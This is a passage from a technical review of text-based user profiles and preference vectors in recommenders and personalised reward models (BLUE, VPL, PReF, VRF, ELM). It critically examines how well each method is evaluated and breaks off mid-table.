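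On Amazon films, training both the encoder and the writer raised NDCG@20 from 0.023 to 0.049. Training the encoder alone raised it to 0.046, so training the writer added little. Training the writer helped more on books, where a smaller language model scored 0.174 with neither part trained, 0.198 with a trained encoder, 0.240 with a trained writer and 0.274 with both. LightGCN, which uses behaviour data, scored 0.053 on films and 0.259 on books, so the text-based vectors did worse than it on films and better on books.

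Gao and colleagues also tested the system without the profile. The same encoder, trained directly on the list of four films and their descriptions, scored 0.054, which is better than the full system, although a profile has the advantage that a person can read it. They had expected some loss from using a profile because it is a summary. A shorter limit made the loss worse, and profiles of at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 0.032.

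A writer rewarded only for rankings could drift into a code that only the encoder can use. To discourage this, Gao and colleagues penalised the writer for moving too far from its original style. They then showed profiles to crowdworkers, who had to guess which of two films the person watched next. The crowdworkers were right 58.9% of the time with trained profiles, 54.7% with untrained ones and 57.1% with the raw list. The trained profiles' advantage over the other two was not statistically significant. Training doesn't seem to have made the profiles less readable, but none of these texts helped people much, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

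### BLUE

Tan and colleagues call their method BLUE. It also trains the writer, but normally leaves the encoder fixed, as a company renting someone else's embedding service would have to. Each profile yields two vectors. One, e₁, encodes the person's last ten interactions followed by the profile, and the other, e₂, encodes the profile alone. The writer's reward is

R = R_text + R_emb(e₁) + R_emb(e₂).

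R_text is 1 if the language model, given only the profile, picks the person's next item in a multiple-choice question, and 0 if it doesn't. R_emb is the average of two log-probabilities. The first is

log [ exp(s(e, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(e, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(e, hⱼ)/τ) ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, h⁺ is the embedding of the next item, the hⱼ are embeddings of items the person didn't choose, and τ controls how much small differences count. With a single wrong item this is the Bradley–Terry model with utility s/τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the profile's vector has a similarity of 0.6 to the right item and 0.5 to the wrong one. The probability is then 0.73 and its logarithm −0.31. A rewritten profile that raises the first similarity to 0.7 brings the probability to 0.88 and the logarithm to −0.13.

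The second log-probability conversely measures how well the item identifies this user among the others in the batch. It discourages generic profiles. A profile like "Enjoys good-quality products" might put a user's vector reasonably close to the right item, but it would put everyone else's vector there too.

For each person the writer produces a group of profiles, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

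Tan and colleagues used a writer with 1 billion parameters and an encoder with 0.6 billion. They trained the writer on about 107,000 examples from Amazon's clothing, shoes and jewellery department. They tested it on clothing, three other Amazon departments and Google reviews of places in New York state. Each test covered 1,200 to 1,350 people with at least 20 past interactions each. For each person, the candidates were the true next item and 99 random items the person had never interacted with. The table gives recall@10, for which guessing would score 0.10.

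| Text given to the fixed encoder | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Google reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.175 | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| Last ten interactions | 0.168 | 0.215 | 0.177 | 0.246 | 0.342 |
| Untrained profile | 0.206 | 0.398 | 0.198 | 0.318 | 0.335 |
| LangPTune profile | 0.253 | 0.403 | 0.217 | 0.341 | 0.301 |
| BLUE profile | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.250 | 0.368 | 0.367 |
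| Last ten + untrained profile | 0.255 | 0.442 | 0.237 | 0.345 | 0.387 |
| Last ten + BLUE profile | **0.306** | **0.516** | **0.267** | **0.376** | **0.436** |

Training improved the profile in every department, including those absent from the writer's training. The profile also gave better predictions than the whole history, which is more surprising because the writer had only that history to work from. This is probably because an encoder built for prose handles a long list of products badly. In LangPTune, the raw list did better than the profile once the encoder had been trained on it, which fits this explanation.

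Tan and colleagues then removed parts of the reward, keeping the last ten interactions in the input. Without R_emb, recall fell from 0.306 to 0.252 on clothing and from 0.516 to 0.412 on books. An untrained profile reached 0.442 on books, so training the writer only on multiple-choice questions made its text less useful to the encoder than no training at all. Removing R_text hardly changed recall (0.300 and 0.516), but when a language model chose the next item from the profile and the last ten interactions, its accuracy on clothing fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. These results suggest that the encoder and a language model reading the profile benefit from somewhat different texts.

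Whether BLUE predicts better than vectors learned from behaviour depends on whether the models were trained in the domain being tested. For this comparison, Tan and colleagues also trained the encoder. On clothing, where all the models were trained, SASRec-Sem, which learns from sequences of purchases, had a recall of 0.526 and BLUE had 0.406. When the same models were tested on books without further training, SASRec-Sem's recall fell to 0.371 and BLUE's rose to 0.500. BLUE also did better in the other three new domains.

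When each model instead trains in the department where it is tested, models based on behaviour do better than Tan and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that BLUE has the best average performance across the five datasets. In their results, BLUE does have the best average NDCG, by 0.330 to 0.328, but its average recall is 0.524, compared with 0.579 for the best sequence model. On electronics, the scores are 0.347 and 0.581. Text is most useful when a recommender is new to a shop, and a recommender with plenty of local data can do better without it.

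The profiles also leave out useful information. When Tan and colleagues asked a larger language model to predict a person's star ratings for clothing, its predictions were off by 1.60 stars on average with the BLUE profile and by 1.05 with the person's whole history. The reward is based on what a person picks next, so it does little to encourage profiles that record how harshly the person rates.

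Tan and colleagues' worked example illustrates how little we can learn about a description from a correct prediction. One shopper had bought workwear, jewellery and casual clothes. In the main text, they praise BLUE's profile for identifying a core preference for workwear and criticise rival profiles for overemphasising children's clothing. In the caption, they criticise the rivals for focusing on workwear and credit BLUE with noticing the children's clothing, because the next purchase was for a baby. These explanations of why the profile worked can't both be right, and the ranking test would give it the same score either way.

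### "I don't like horror"

Text encoders often get the sign of a weight wrong, although under the theory in the previous section a plain statement fixes at least the sign. The clearest recent measurement comes from models that match text to sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compares descriptions of the form "P, with Y" and "P, with no Y", and finds that adding "no" moves the text's embedding only 30% as far as swapping the content does, so searches for recordings without a sound tend to return recordings that contain it.

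These encoders learned from captions, so the 30% may not apply to those used in recommenders, but the problem also occurs with text. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity. Most general-purpose encoders fail to place the headline closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) report that embedding-based search models underperform on queries containing negation.

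An encoder that misses a negation can move a preference vector in the wrong direction, which is worse than losing detail. Suppose a person's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to horror films, and they add "I don't like horror" to their profile. If the encoder responds mainly to the word "horror", the similarity might rise to 0.3, and the recommender will show them more horror films. *Textual User Taste* describes the same problem with electronic music. Encoding the negated request increased its similarity to electronic music, although positive requests moved recommendations in the intended direction.

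*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the failure to the way encoders infer a word's meaning from the words around it, since "I like horror" and "I don't like horror" appear in similar contexts. The paper's remedy is further training on contrasting examples generated by a large language model. *Textual User Taste* recommends handling dislikes outside the embedding, through explicit reasoning or a filter. For instance, a language model could first sort a profile into likes and dislikes, and the recommender could then subtract each item's similarity to the dislikes from its score.

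Such a fix would rely on something language models already do well, so the failure helps explain why translation lags. The sentence is easy to parse, but its meaning gets lost when the text is turned into a vector. Ranking tests are poorly suited to detecting this loss, because 99 random products may include few that the person dislikes strongly enough to have mentioned. An encoder that ignores every "not" could therefore still score well.

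### Who wrote the text

People often say "not" and "except" when they describe their own tastes, but these tests seldom use their descriptions. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most work on written profiles has extracted keywords from reviews or prompted a language model with data from the person's history. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) say that they knew of no large open dataset of preferences that people had expressed in language, and that collecting one would be difficult and expensive. They therefore inferred profiles from ratings and from reviews, which at least contain the person's own vocabulary.

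LangPTune and BLUE therefore test how well a model summarises behaviour, which is a different skill from understanding what someone says. A statement can contain information that is missing from the history a summary is based on. The shopper who bought baby clothes might have told a recommender months earlier that a baby was on the way. A profile written from purchases couldn't include that until the shopper had bought something that suggested it.

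*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for text. It compares a table of users' interactions with items, free-form text profiles, and a short list of readable features that a language model derives from the profiles. Predictions from text substantially outperform those from the interaction table when there is little history, and stay competitive as the history grows. The derived features keep most of the text's predictive power, and combining all three works best. Cruz and colleagues don't say in their abstract who wrote the profiles. If users wrote them, the result is direct evidence that statements carry information that choices lack, but if a model wrote them from past choices, it is another result about summarising.

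Some studies start from people's own words. Sanner and colleagues collected participants' descriptions because controlled comparisons between such descriptions and lists of liked items were "very limited", but they put the descriptions in a prompt without turning them into vectors. Manning, Horton and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their tastes over roles they might be assigned, then had a language model convert each description into numerical utilities, which were used to match people with roles. In a follow-up experiment, participants preferred these matches to simpler alternatives when many people were competing for the same roles. This method encodes a statement as numbers, although a utility for each role doesn't necessarily reveal the weights behind it.

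*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to turn whatever is known about a user into a prior over the weights of a choice model. The user's later choices then update this prior. Comparing it with priors that draw on past users' choices can show how much the language model's knowledge contributes at the start, and whether any advantage remains once the user has made enough choices.

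## Prediction tests of user vectors in reward models

Chat assistants usually learn about their users by having them choose between two responses. Researchers fit a preference vector to each person's choices and test it on held-out choices. People don't have to describe their preferences, so these methods use such descriptions late, if at all.

### What one reward model averages away

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who is asking. Suppose 70% of users prefer formal answers, 30% prefer casual ones, and everyone picks their preferred style 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a utility difference of 2. Across all users, the formal answer wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 65% of comparisons. The reward model fits this with a utility difference of 0.63, a mild preference for formality that no user in the group has. An assistant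 trained on this reward would write formally for all of them.

The shared model predicts 65% of these choices correctly, and a model given each user's side would predict 88%. User vectors can therefore improve accuracy by at most 23 percentage points. This gap shrinks if people mostly agree, because the shared model is already right about nearly everyone, or if people choose inconsistently.

### Inferring a hidden variable

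Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. It uses two networks. The encoder reads some of a user's comparisons and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each entry of a vector z, which describe a bell curve of plausible values. The decoder is a reward model that takes a z drawn from these curves as an extra input, r(x, y, z). Training adjusts both networks to maximise

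E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − β·KL,

where y⁺ is the response the user chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. KL is a penalty for moving away from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and β sets its weight. For one entry of z, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), so an entry with mean 1 and variance 0.25 costs 0.82. This discourages the encoder from memorising each user.

An encoder can avoid the penalty entirely by outputting the standard curve for every user. Then z is random noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and VPL becomes a shared reward model. This failure is called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026) write that, to their knowledge, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is the first paper to report it in preference learning. They suggest two causes. First, comparisons between long texts are noisy and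 hard to compress, so the encoder's output is unreliable and the decoder learns to disregard it. Second, the decoder receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices without information about the user.

Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting active units, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. In a simple dataset with two kinds of simulated user, who disagreed only about dogs and cats, VPL reached 99.7% accuracy with a language model of 3 billion parameters but 75.3% with one of 8 billion. A harder dataset had four kinds of simulated user, each of whom chose the response that GPT-4 had scored higher on one quality: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. On this dataset, VPL had no active units at any penalty weight β they tried. The smallest weight was 0.0000003, so the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause of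 the collapse.

Their remedy uses the symmetry of comparisons. Swapping the chosen and rejected response in every pair creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes. In the linear model, if θ is the best fit to the original choices, −θ is the best fit to the swapped ones. Kim and Kim noticed that when VPL worked, its encoder had learned something similar, with the mean changing sign under a swap and the variance staying the same. When VPL collapsed, swapping changed neither. They therefore added a loss

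½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and η balances the two terms. The first term is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, so an encoder that gives both users the same non-zero mean pays the full amount.

They also replaced the bell curve with a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. To do this, the encoder outputs an extra vector c, which the method splits into two parts. If c is (3, 1) for the real user and (−1, 1) for the imaginary one, half the difference is (2, 0) and half the sum is (1, 1). Half the difference changes sign under a swap, so it can represent the direction of the user's preferences, and the method uses it to shift z. Half the sum stays the same, so it can represent background such as the topics of the prompts, and the method uses it to stretch z.

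With the 8-billion-parameter model and four kinds of user, a shared reward model predicted 57.4% of choices, VPL 57.1% and the swap-guided method 62.2%. The swap loss accounts for only part of the gain. Adding it alone to VPL gave 57.2% and no active units. The flexible distribution gave 59.1% alone, and 62.1% when combined with either the swap loss or a component that lets the decoder adjust how much it relies on z.

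User vectors can also avoid collapse, vary between users, and look informative in a plot without helping to predict what users choose. With only two kinds of user, VPL had up to 91% active units and still did no better than the shared model.

The only language in this method is the prompts and responses that the encoder reads. Kim and Kim coloured each user by type to check that the types separate in z, but they didn't decode z into words or encode any statements from users.

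### Shared directions and personal weights

The alternative is to use a basis, as LoRe does, with each user's own weights over it:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)·V w_u.

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of a prompt and response, the columns of V are the shared directions, and w_u holds user u's weights. The product V w_u is a full preference vector, with 4,096 entries in one of the studies below. With V fixed, finding a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

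Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code for LoRe, which had looked very accurate when its developers published it. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected ones reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could pick the preferred response from this formatting alone. Formatting both the same way reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe started from. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

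In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call their version PReF. It starts by factorizing the matrix of training choices, with pairs of responses in place of films. Training then refines both the user weights and a network that computes the shared scores, while penalizing the length of the weight vectors.

PReF also chooses which comparisons to show a new user. After each answer, it picks the pair of responses for which the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights makes the outcome hardest to predict. If a user's answers have determined their weight on length but not on humour, for example, it shows two responses of similar length, one funny and one serious. With this method, 15 comparisons were as informative as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to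 perform equally well.

The training data came from simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose versus concise and formal versus informal. The other was based on PRISM, for which about 1,500 people from 75 countries compared chatbot responses. PReF requires different users to judge the same pairs of responses, which PRISM's participants didn't do, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o read each participant's profile and choose on their behalf. This produced about 110,000 choices.

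In the PRISM experiment, GPT-4o made those simulated choices from a text profile of each participant. The profile contained the participant's description of their values, the instructions they would give a chatbot, their age and religion, and ratings of qualities such as creativity on a scale up to 100. PReF then turned the choices into weights. Together, GPT-4o and PReF form an indirect encoder of preference statements, although Shenfeld and colleagues don't present them as one.

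They also compared the vector with the simulated participants' written instructions. Responses generated with those instructions in the prompt beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, as judged by a language model. PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Because the participants chose on the basis of their whole profiles, their comparisons could give PReF information that the written instructions left out, so these results don't show that vectors are better than statements.

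### What the volunteers chose

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, according to the main text, though an appendix breaks down the results for 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each saw 30 prompts with two responses and could pick either response or neither. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons to learn each person's weights, using shared directions from the 84 simulated users. The other 15 compared GPT-4o's default response with a personalised one.

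Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated a pool of revisions of the default response, each with a prompt asking for randomly chosen traits such as "formal" and "humorous". The prompts used no information about the volunteer, including the volunteer's weights. The reward model then scored the pool with those weights, and the volunteer saw the highest-scoring revision.

The personalised response won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred it almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. This is the only test in this group of methods where people judged responses chosen using their own learned weights. But volunteers compared the personalised response only with the unrevised default, so it may have won because it suited the individual or because it suited people in general. Comparing it with a revision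 chosen using the average person's weights, or another volunteer's, would have distinguished these explanations.

PReF used GPT-4 to name its shared directions afterwards. For each main direction of variation, GPT-4 read the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and labeled the difference, with labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Some labels closely matched the traits used to generate the data. This is encouraging, but directions are easier to name when the data varies along seven known traits than when it comes from real users.

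### Tracking uncertainty

LoRe and PReF give each user a single list of weights, however many comparisons the user has made. Variational reward factorization (VRF), from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), instead gives each user a bell curve, as VPL does. An encoder turns each comparison into an estimate with its own variance, and VRF combines the estimates, weighting each by its precision, as Sumers and colleagues did with teachers' messages. The curve therefore narrows as a user makes more comparisons.

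VRF represents each shared direction as a bell curve too, and gives a user more weight on the directions whose curves are close to theirs. Its predictions are less confident when the directions disagree about a pair of responses. Suppose a user has a weight of ½ on each of two directions, which favour the first response by 3 and −1. The average of 1 would normally give a 73% chance of choosing the first response. The variance around that average is 4, so VRF divides the average by √(1 + π × 4/8) = 1.60, which lowers the probability to 65%.

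This adjustment can reflect mixed tastes as well as a lack of information about the user. VRF would make equally cautious predictions for a person whose mixed tastes are well established, because their weights would also be ½ and ½. But its probabilities were better calibrated than the shared model's on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

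The table below compares each method against a shared model trained on the same choices. VRF's accuracies are averages over both users in the training data and new users. The row for Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues' method, covers new users only.

| Method | Choices | Users | Shared model | With user vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-guided learning | Simulated, four values | – | 57.4% | 62.2% |
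| VRF | Simulated, very diverse tastes | 2,000 | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| VRF | Human, summaries of Reddit posts | 40 | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| VRF | Human, PRISM | 1,246 | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Human, Community Alignment | 60 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The number of comparisons per user varied widely. VRF had 150 training comparisons from each training annotator and 50 from each new one on the Reddit summaries, but about nine per person on PRISM. Reward Basis Decomposition had 50 from each new user in the result shown.

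User vectors add about five points for simulated users and at most two for real ones. Simulated users consistently follow the differences that researchers built into them. On PRISM, neither LoRe (60.0%) nor VPL (59.2%) improved on the shared model's 60.1%.

VRF's gain of 1.7 points on PRISM may not come from knowing the individual either. When VRF was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the shared model, even though it still had user vectors. VRF's lead over the best rival was also largest when it had seen only one comparison from each new user. If the lead came from learning about the person, one would expect it to be smallest there. The paper's explanation that shared patterns help most when there is little data is plausible, but a better model of what everyone likes would produce the same result.

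Like PReF, VRF adds verbal descriptions after training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read ten comparisons from the users closest to each shared direction and described what drove their choices, with labels such as "conversational & natural". In a test of how well the reward models select responses, GPT-5 mini then wrote eight candidates in the labelled styles, and each reward model picked one. The labels made the candidates differ, but users didn't see the labels or say whether they fitted.

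### Common and diverging preferences

Reward Basis Decomposition tests directly whether the personal part of a vector contributes anything. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + δ_u).

If the shared weights w̄ are (1.0, 0.5) and a user's own weights are (1.5, 0.5), the deviation δ_u is (0.5, 0). Separate penalties on the size of V w̄ and V δ_u keep both parts from overfitting. After training, setting every δ_u to zero leaves a model of the shared preferences, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed.

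The test on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, used 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The method predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model and 61% for LoRe, which had fitted 99.5% of its training data. Removing users' deviations from the common preferences changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations were still not useful when the penalty on them was removed, or when the test included only users with at least 250 comparisons. Using five comparisons to learn a new user's deviation lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and using 50 was still no better than using the common preferences alone.

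A method that can't find personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues checked it on 60 invented users with known tastes. These users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per user.

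The method can therefore find strong personal preferences when they exist in a form it can represent. The planted preference was strong, half the size of a typical difference between two responses, so the method could have missed weaker ones. Eldagla and colleagues also note that personal preferences might not be encoded the way their method assumes. They used embeddings from one pretrained reward model, and its training had already shaped those embeddings around shared preferences.

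They could describe only the common direction in words, because the personal deviations on real data were not reproducible. For each of eleven concepts, such as confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses that differed in that quality, and they used the average difference between the paired embeddings as the concept's direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each concept's direction and the common direction. Seven of the eleven concepts did significantly better than chance, where random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size.

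The names still describe very little of the direction. Confidence had the highest cosine, 0.077, so it accounts for 0.6% (0.077²) of the direction's squared length. The results also depend on which model wrote the examples. When a second model received the same prompts for six of the concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.67 with the first model's. For "repetition" the cosine was −0.25, so whether people appear to like repetition would depend on which model's examples were used.

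Another result casts doubt on this kind of naming, even with perfect concepts. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users in half and fitted a common direction to each half. The two directions gave similar scores to held-out responses, with a correlation of 0.92, but their cosine was only 0.37. This can happen when responses vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose the response embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The vectors (0.3, 0.95) and (0.3, −0.95) have a cosine of −0.82, but their scores have a correlation of +0.82 because most of the differences between responses lie on the first axis.

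A description based on cosines could therefore make these two vectors look like near-opposites even though they rank most responses alike. This adds to the rotation problem, because the vector can change without much effect on its predictions even when the axes are fixed. Labels based on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as in PReF, partly avoid the problem because they depend on how the vector scores responses.

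### Leaving the preferences in words

Other methods keep the user's preferences as text. Nam and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model to summarize users' preferences. Kim and Kim cite their work on the difficulty of compressing comparisons into a single vector. POPI also trains a model to write a preference summary, which a second model uses to generate the response.

Giving a model more text about a user doesn't always help, because the model may not use the information well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised reward models, found that accuracy fell when the prompt included users' raw profiles. Similarly, in the previous section's recommender results, a fixed encoder usually predicted purchases better from a short profile than from the whole history that the profile summarised.

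PRISM's participants rated how much they value qualities such as creativity and factuality, and also chose between responses. Researchers could therefore fit a vector to each participant's choices and check whether people who say they value creativity have vectors that reward creative responses. None of the four papers does this. Shenfeld and colleagues used the participants' profiles to simulate choices, and in VRF's evaluation, the language model that judged responses received them. The other two papers did not use the profiles. If the personal part of a vector adds as little as Eldagla and colleagues found, the comparison might show no relationship, even for participants who described their preferences accurately.

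## Round-trip tests of describing a vector in words

The labels in the previous section, such as "Informal vs. Formal", came from language models that read examples a vector scores highly. A language model can also read the vector itself and describe it. A round-trip test checks whether the description is good enough for somebody who has only that description to recover the vector, or at least its predictions.

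### Putting a vector where a word would go

A language model first replaces each token of its input with a vector from a table. A developer can insert a vector that isn't in the table, as long as it has the right number of entries and lies in a region where the model responds sensibly. User embeddings usually meet neither condition. For example, LLaMA-7B's token vectors have 4,096 entries, while a recommender's user embedding might have 64, on axes that the language model wasn't trained on.

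An adapter is a small network that converts one kind of vector into another. The simplest is a single matrix, which needs 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights to turn 64 numbers into 4,096. The developer puts the adapter's output into a prompt in place of a word, then trains the adapter to make the correct answer more probable.

In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (2023), Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues used this approach at Google to build the Embedding Language Model (ELM). ELM combines a two-layer adapter with a small version of the language model PaLM 2. For the film tasks below, they trained only the adapter for 20,000 steps, then the adapter and the language model together for another 300,000.

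They found the first stage essential even on a toy task, where the model had to answer "one" for the vector (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). When they trained everything at once, the model still gave the same answer to both vectors after 100,000 steps. When they trained the adapter first, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. The failure of joint training resembles the posterior collapse in the previous section, where a decoder learned to ignore the user's vector.

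### Learning to describe films and users

Training also requires texts that describe the vectors. Tennenholtz and colleagues used MovieLens, a dataset of 25 million ratings of about 62,000 films by 163,000 users. They made each film's vector by running its plot descriptions and reviews through a text encoder and averaging the results. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the texts. For each of 24 tasks, it received a film's title and an instruction, such as to summarise the plot, write a negative review or invent a funnier version. ELM then learned to produce the same answer from the same instruction, with the film's vector in place of its title.

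They trained a separate model to write user profiles. Its user embeddings came from matrix factorization, so the embeddings contained only information from the ratings. To create each target profile for ELM, they picked five films the user had rated highly and five the user had rated poorly, then asked PaLM 2-L to describe someone with those tastes in ten bullet points.

ELM therefore learned to imitate another model's guess. The average user had rated about 154 films, and all those ratings shaped the vector, but the profile reflected only ten of them. If a user's love of musicals didn't show in those ten, the training text would leave it out, even if the vector represented it clearly.

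The guesses also contain claims that the evidence can't support. One user liked *Die Hard 2* and *The Matrix* and disliked *Predator*, among other films, and PaLM 2-L generated the claim that this person appreciates a good soundtrack. Tennenholtz and colleagues ran a second experiment on Amazon clothing reviews. One sample profile draws on a review of a hat, yet it includes the user's shoe size and a claim that they don't want to wear socks in summer. A decoder trained on such profiles also learns to invent details.

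### Scoring the text

Tennenholtz and colleagues introduced two measures of whether a text matches its vector. Semantic consistency turns the text back into a vector and compares it with the original:

SC(o, w) = cos(P(o), w),

where w is the original vector, o is the text that ELM wrote about it, and P is a text encoder.

Behavioural consistency measures whether the text predicts the right choices. For a user profile, a ranker sorts films by how similar their embeddings are to the profile's embedding, and the measure compares this order with the user's own ratings. It uses either NDCG or Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For a text about a film, the ranker sorts users instead.

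Across the 24 film tasks, semantic consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 and behavioural consistency from 0.46 to 0.96. A hundred human raters also scored the texts from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Semantic consistency | Behavioural consistency | Raters: fits the plot | Raters: task quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot summary | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Positive review | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
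| Negative review | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Funnier version of the film | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Similarities and differences of two random films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| What two neighbouring films have in common | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Positive and negative reviews have almost the same semantic consistency, so the measure seems to respond mainly to which film a text is about. Texts describing an invented, funnier version of a film should be further from the film's vector, but they still scored 0.88. This matters little for describing films, but it would be a serious flaw for preference vectors, because a measure that gives similar scores to "loves war films" and "hates war films" wouldn't show when a decoder gets the sign wrong.

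The raters' scores also differ from the automatic measures. Raters were very positive about the task with the lowest consistency on both measures, and they gave their worst scores to a task with fairly good consistency. This may be partly because a text about two films has no single vector to match.

High human ratings also don't show that ELM extracted much from the vector. In the Amazon experiment, raters judged whether a positive review could plausibly have appeared under a product, and they gave ELM's reviews 0.91 and the products' real reviews 0.85. For consistency with the product's description, the scores were 0.92 and 0.76. Real customers write about odd things, like their daughter's height, so a fluent model can outscore a real review of socks by writing what is typical for socks.

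For Amazon user profiles, ELM scored 0.89 for semantic consistency and 0.87 for behavioural consistency, and raters gave the profiles 0.84 for fitting the user. Tennenholtz and colleagues computed the 0.89 by comparing ELM's profile with the one PaLM 2-L had written, so it shows that ELM imitates its training texts well. It isn't a true round trip, because a user embedding learned from ratings and a text embedding belong to different spaces.

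Behavioural consistency for MovieLens users appears in charts, separately from the film-task results. One chart covers invented users, whose vectors lie halfway between those of two real users. ELM's profiles of these invented users were more consistent than the blends GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L wrote from the two real users' text profiles. This is a good demonstration of something only a vector decoder can do, since GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L never received the vectors.

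### When errors raise the score

Behavioural consistency may be a less strict measure than its use of real ratings suggests, because most users haven't rated most films. Tennenholtz and colleagues selected films at random and counted unrated films as zero stars. The average user has rated about 0.25% of the catalogue, so if each film was equally likely to be selected, nearly every selected film counted as zero. A film that the user watched and hated gets one star, so it ranks above every film they haven't seen.

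The ranker used the same text encoder that made the film vectors. Encoders of this kind often handle negation badly, so "dislikes horror" can move a profile towards horror films. If the user has given one star to several horror films, this raises the score, because the measure is higher when those films rank above the unrated ones. The encoder's error and the measure's error cancel out, so a profile that would produce terrible recommendations gets a good score.

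Using one encoder for both jobs also makes the film scores hard to interpret. Suppose every film's vector is either (3, 1) or (3, −1), where the first number represents being a text about a film and the second represents everything that distinguishes one film from another. A decoder could write the same vague paragraph for every film, conveying nothing about any particular one. If that paragraph's embedding is (3, 0), it has a cosine of 0.95 with both vectors.

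### Comparing with the wrong vector

Controls can measure how much of the decoder's score depends on the vector. In a shuffled control, the experimenter gives the decoder another user's vector but still scores its text against the original user. If profiles score 0.89 with the right vector and 0.85 with another user's, the right vector added 0.04. In a no-vector control, the decoder trains on the same profiles without any vectors, so it can learn only what people are typically like.

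Another control, particularly suited to preference vectors, would be to decode −θ, the vector of Kim and Kim's imaginary user with opposite tastes. A good decoder should swap the likes and dislikes. A statement that appears in both profiles, such as "enjoys thought-provoking films", is filler.

Tennenholtz and colleagues report neither a shuffled nor a no-vector control for ELM, although their charts for user profiles include a random ranking as a baseline. Their closest test to such a control moves a user's vector along a concept activation vector for "funny". ELM's profile of the moved vector included a liking for funny films, whereas PaLM 2-L had written that this user was not a fan of comedies. This is suggestive, but the right comparison is with ELM's profile of the unmoved vector, which might also have mentioned funny films. The new profile also includes a dislike of films that are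 "too slow-paced or boring", which appears in the same words in PaLM 2-L's profile of the *Die Hard 2* fan.

A recent test on images shows how large an effect these controls can have. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a decoder can recover from a single embedding. They gave each of seven public embedding models its own decoder, made of an adapter and a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each decoder answered questions about a picture using only the picture's embedding. The 900 test questions cover natural images, text within photographs, and documents such as charts and receipts. The benchmark contains no user vectors.

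They ran the controls on an embedding model that scored 32.9%.

| What the decoder received with the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The right image's embedding | 32.9% |
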